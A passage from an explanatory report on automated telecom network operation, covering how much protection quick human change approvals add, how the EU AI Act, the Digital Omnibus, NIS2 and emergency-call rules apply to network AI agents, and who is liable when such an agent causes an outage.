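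The failures described earlier limit this argument. Meta's audit tool had a bug, the check at AWS was out of date, and Aether flagged about half of the sound changes in its synthetic tests. People also know things that may be missing from the data, such as that a technician is standing beside the router or that a festival opens tonight. But they may not remember these things when they do a five-minute review 90 times a day.

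An operator could test how much protection human approval adds by measuring the share of faulty changes missed by the automatic checks that reviewers catch. Approval adds no protection against faults that the software has already stopped. The operator would collect faulty changes that pass all the automatic checks, from past incidents or from engineers asked to invent them. It would mix these into the ordinary review queue without telling the reviewers, and block them afterwards whatever the reviewers decided. It would run the test with five-minute and 20-minute reviews, and also count how many sound changes reviewers rejected or delayed.

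If hurried reviewers caught none of 50 such faults, they would probably catch less than 6% of the faults that get past the machine, by the calculation used earlier for Aether. The operator could then drop the five-minute review with little loss. If they caught a fifth, the 21 reviewers would stop one fault every five days, which would take about 830 hours of work. That much work would not be worthwhile for handover settings, which software can reverse in minutes, but would be well worth it for a change that could take down the core.

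No operator appears to have published such a test. TM Forum could require one for certification, which would show whether an operator's human approvers catch anything. Until then, there is a strong case for automatic checks on every change but little case for adding a quick human approval. For the few changes that could affect the whole network, a slow review by an engineer who has time to disagree still looks worth the money.

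## The EU AI Act and outage rules: what the law asks of automated network operation

Unlike TM Forum's voluntary controls, the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is legally binding. It sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" AI systems, including some that help to run critical infrastructure. Most of the network automation described so far probably falls outside this class, and the high-risk rules do not start until December 2027. For now, older laws on network security, outages and emergency calls matter more, and they apply whether an engineer, a script or an AI agent caused the failure.

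### Which networks the AI Act covers

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI. Point 2 covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not mention telecoms, so whether it covers telecoms networks depends on what "critical digital infrastructure" means.

Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to a list in a 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities. That list includes providers of public communications networks and services, internet exchanges, DNS services, cloud providers and data centres. It therefore covers ordinary mobile and broadband operators, but probably not a private 5G network inside a factory.

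In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission interprets point 2 as applying only to an operator that a member state has formally identified as a critical entity. The law firm McCann FitzGerald notes in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) that the same AI system would then fall outside point 2 at an operator without that status. An identified operator need not reveal its status to suppliers, since it can require compliance in the purchase contract.

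A court could reject this condition, because Recital 55 refers to the infrastructure on the list without mentioning formal identification. The Commission planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). Even the final version will not be binding. The Commission acknowledges in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

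### What counts as a safety component

The EU changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. A component now qualifies in either of two ways:

- Its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property.

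The purpose test depends on the purpose set by the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed. Under the regulation's preamble, a system does not have a safety function if it is intended solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation. The failure test still applies, and the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte says in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that it can cover systems that seem unrelated to safety.

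Recital 55 is narrower than the failure test, which read literally could cover much of a telephone network, because people cannot call an ambulance when the network is down. The recital describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity or the health and safety of people and property, but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitors and fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres. Components used only for cybersecurity do not count.

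The Commission's draft is even narrower, because it focuses on directly protecting the infrastructure's physical integrity and gives little weight to the recital's alternative, directly protecting people.

Human approval makes almost no difference to whether a system is classed as high-risk. The Commission says that a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class simply by requiring a person to be involved. A fire alarm controller that waits for an engineer's confirmation is still high-risk. TM Forum's autonomy levels do not determine the classification either, and a Level 4 energy optimiser can be outside the high-risk class.

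### Three systems under the test

| System | Is safety its purpose? | Could its failure endanger people? | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-saving optimiser | No | Only if it removes coverage | No, fairly clearly |
| Agent that restores service after faults | Usually not | Yes, indirectly | Probably not, but open to argument |
| System that protects emergency-call routing | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

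**The energy-saving optimiser** is the easiest case because the draft places AI that optimises a network or predicts its load outside point 2. Such an optimiser could stop emergency calls if it wrongly switched off every cell in a valley, but it does not fit Recital 55 because it does not directly protect anyone. The Commission also takes backups into account, and Rakuten's energy loop leaves at least a 4G cell running when it switches off a 5G one.

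The classification of **the restoration agent** is less certain. The draft excludes AI that manages trouble tickets or improves a network's operations, and restoring service resembles both. However, in the Commission's examples for electricity grids, on its page *Critical Infrastructure*, a program that warns a control room of a coming power cut is outside the class partly because it does not act by itself. A restoration agent does, so that reason would not apply to it.

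The grid examples are also hard to reconcile. Software that detects anomalies is high-risk if it supports decisions about load, stability or shutdown, but not if people check the anomalies to improve their decisions. Many real systems would fit both descriptions. The best argument for excluding a restoration agent from the high-risk category is that it brings back a service and does not directly protect equipment or people from physical harm.

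That argument fails if the agent also has a safety task, such as cutting the power to an overheating battery at a base station. The Commission treats linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so adding the battery task could make the repair agents high-risk too. An operator can make this less likely by keeping the battery controller separate.

**The emergency-call system** is the hardest case. Suppose it monitors the path to the emergency call centre and reroutes calls when that path fails. It fits the amended definition and Recital 55 well, because its purpose is to protect people and the network can carry calls without it. The draft would probably exclude it, because the draft focuses on physical integrity and a failed call does not damage the network.

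Another entry in Annex III, point 5(d), covers AI that classifies emergency calls or dispatches responders. The Commission excludes AI that carries emergency-call traffic from that entry, reasoning that it may affect availability but is "not inherently responsible for triggering harmful outcomes". This exclusion does not strictly apply to point 2, but the draft uses almost the same words in its chapter on critical infrastructure.

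The Act's wording seems to support treating the system as high-risk, and a cautious provider would do so. Oddly, the backup that protects emergency calls would then be high-risk, but the program that normally routes them would not, because the network cannot function without it.

### What a high-risk system would need

Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify and reduce foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and test the system against measures and probability thresholds chosen in advance. For the emergency-call system, the provider might allow the system to miss at most 1% of path failures. By the rule of three, the system would have to catch about 300 different failures without a miss to support that figure. A digital twin could supply many of these tests, but the Act doesn't require a twin or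 specify these figures.

Under Article 12, the system must automatically log events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation. The operator must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A bare list of commands would be of limited use to investigators after an outage, and the fuller change records that Zhang and colleagues propose would help them more.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions. A single accuracy figure may not be enough, since Claude Code's rate of false diagnoses depended heavily on how much detail the tickets gave. An operator would also need to know the test conditions.

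### Oversight without approving each action

Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, override it and stop it safely. They also need to be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

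These provisions do not generally require a person to approve each action. The article requires separate confirmation by two people only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Because lawmakers required approval there but not for infrastructure, an operator can argue that it is enough to approve a policy envelope in advance and have an engineer able to intervene.

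The argument works only if the engineer can intervene in time. An agent that could bring down a core network as quickly as the change at Rogers did would need either human approval before it acts or an automatic limit.

Stopping must also leave the system in a safe state. During the AWS outage, stopping the automation in Virginia before the repair would have left the empty DNS record in place. For some networks, a safe stop may have to include a rollback.

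Having engineers approve each action could also fall short of Article 14 if they have to rush their reviews. The Commission still has to issue guidelines on these requirements, so operators do not yet know how strictly authorities will interpret them.

### What applies in December 2026

Under the original Act, the high-risk requirements would have started on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in regulated products, which can include radio equipment, the date is 2 August 2028.

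The requirements described above therefore do not bind any operator as of December 2026. Some other parts of the Act apply, including its bans on certain practices and a duty to support staff in learning about AI. Suppliers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025.

Many systems will stay exempt from the high-risk rules after December 2027, because the rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after that date. The exemption covers the type and model, so a vendor that lawfully sells one copy in November 2027 can keep selling the same design for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

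It is unclear whether replacing the language model inside an agent counts as a significant change. It probably should, since the agent would need retesting, but a vendor would have reason to call the replacement routine maintenance.

### Duties that do not depend on the cause

The EU's 2022 directive on network and information security, NIS2, covers providers of public communications networks whatever their size. They must manage risks to their systems, including risks from suppliers, and prepare for recovery. Any event that compromises the availability of a service counts as an incident under the directive, so a bad update can qualify as well as a cyberattack.

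After a significant incident, the operator must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month of that notification. Its directors must approve and oversee the security measures and can be liable for failures. Separate EU telecoms law requires voice providers to take all necessary measures to keep emergency services reachable. These duties would apply to a failure of the emergency-call system above even if the AI Act did not.

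The United Kingdom has a similar rule on emergency calls. In 2024 its regulator, Ofcom, fined BT, which connects the country's emergency calls, £17.5 million for a fault in June 2023 that caused nearly 14,000 call attempts to fail. A configuration error caused the fault, and BT's first attempt to switch to its backup system also failed. Ofcom penalised BT for being poorly prepared, and it could do the same if an AI agent made such an error.

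In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has long required wireless operators to notify it within two hours of discovering a large outage. An outage can qualify if it lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects 900,000 user-minutes, such as 30,000 users for half an hour. Operators must also pass on all calls to 911, the US emergency number, as RBR's *FCC Settles Verizon 911 Outage Violations* explains.

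### Verizon's outage of 14 January 2026

On 14 January 2026, Verizon's wireless service failed for at least ten hours. Millions of customers lost service, and many could not make calls or send texts, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Seeks Information* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Verizon Says Major Outage Caused by ‘Software Issue’* reports that Verizon attributed the outage to a software issue and found no sign of a cyberattack. Neither Verizon nor the FCC has published anything that links the outage to AI.

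Many phones showed "SOS", which normally means they can still make emergency calls through another operator. But the government of Washington, DC, said in AlertDC's *Final Update* (2026) that the outage had prevented some users from reaching 911. It advised people who still had trouble to use another company's phone or a landline, or to go to a police or fire station.

The FCC opened an inquiry two weeks later and took comments until 16 March. It asked whether 911 calls got through, whether anyone was harmed, and whether Verizon warned emergency call centres in time. It did not ask how Verizon changes its software or who approves the changes in that notice. An operator whose AI agent caused such an outage would face the same questions. No findings or penalty appear to be public as of early December.

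An earlier case suggests what a penalty might look like. In December 2022, a 104-minute Verizon failure stopped hundreds of 911 calls in six states. RBR reports that Verizon agreed to pay $1.05 million and carry out a compliance plan. Compensating customers can cost much more. After the 2026 outage, Verizon offered affected customers a $20 credit, which would cost $20 million if just a million of them took it.

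In its *Incident Report* on another Verizon failure, the FCC also urges operators to test upgrades, new procedures and commands in an environment that simulates both the target network and its load. It presents this testing as good practice, not as a condition for making a change. A digital twin could provide such an environment if it models traffic as well as routes.

### Who is answerable

Suppose an operator buys an agent from an equipment vendor to protect emergency calls. The vendor built the agent on another company's language model. The agent then removes a working route, and emergency calls fail.

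The telecoms regulator will normally hold the operator responsible first. Verizon once argued that a subcontractor handling 911 calls had not told it about a failure until the outage was over. The FCC still held Verizon responsible, according to *Fcc verizon 911 outage fine*, a copy of a 2015 story from The Verge. An operator that blamed its vendor's agent would probably be held responsible too.

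If the agent is high-risk, the AI Act will divide the duties after December 2027. The vendor, as provider, must meet the requirements on risk, logging, accuracy and the design of human oversight. The operator, as deployer, must follow the instructions, monitor the agent and assign competent people to oversee it. The model supplier must give the vendor technical information. Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the vendor and the suppliers of its components, and under the Digital Omnibus, breaches of this duty can now be fined.

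An operator becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. For example, an operator that bought a general troubleshooting agent and then assigned it to protect emergency calls could take on all of a provider's duties.

People can seek compensation under a separate law, the EU's new product liability directive. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable, even without negligence, for defects that cause death, injury or damage to private property. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must still show that the defect caused the harm, which may be difficult if an ambulance might have arrived too late even without the outage. The directive does not cover a shop's lost sales or an operator's fine, so the companies have to settle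 those losses through their contracts.

An operator may be held responsible for software it cannot inspect. *Operator-Controlled 6G* (Soldani, 2026) argues that operators run platforms they cannot modify and AI they cannot audit, and sometimes wait years for a vendor to change how the network behaves. Soldani concludes that operators should own the software that controls their networks. Few operators could build such software themselves, and his employer, Rakuten Mobile, has a sister company that sells it.

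A less drastic remedy is to put the operator's needs in the contract. It needs the agent's logs in readable form, notice before the vendor changes the model, and the right to return to the previous version. It also needs the vendor's engineers to be available during an outage, since the operator's early warning may be due within 24 hours.
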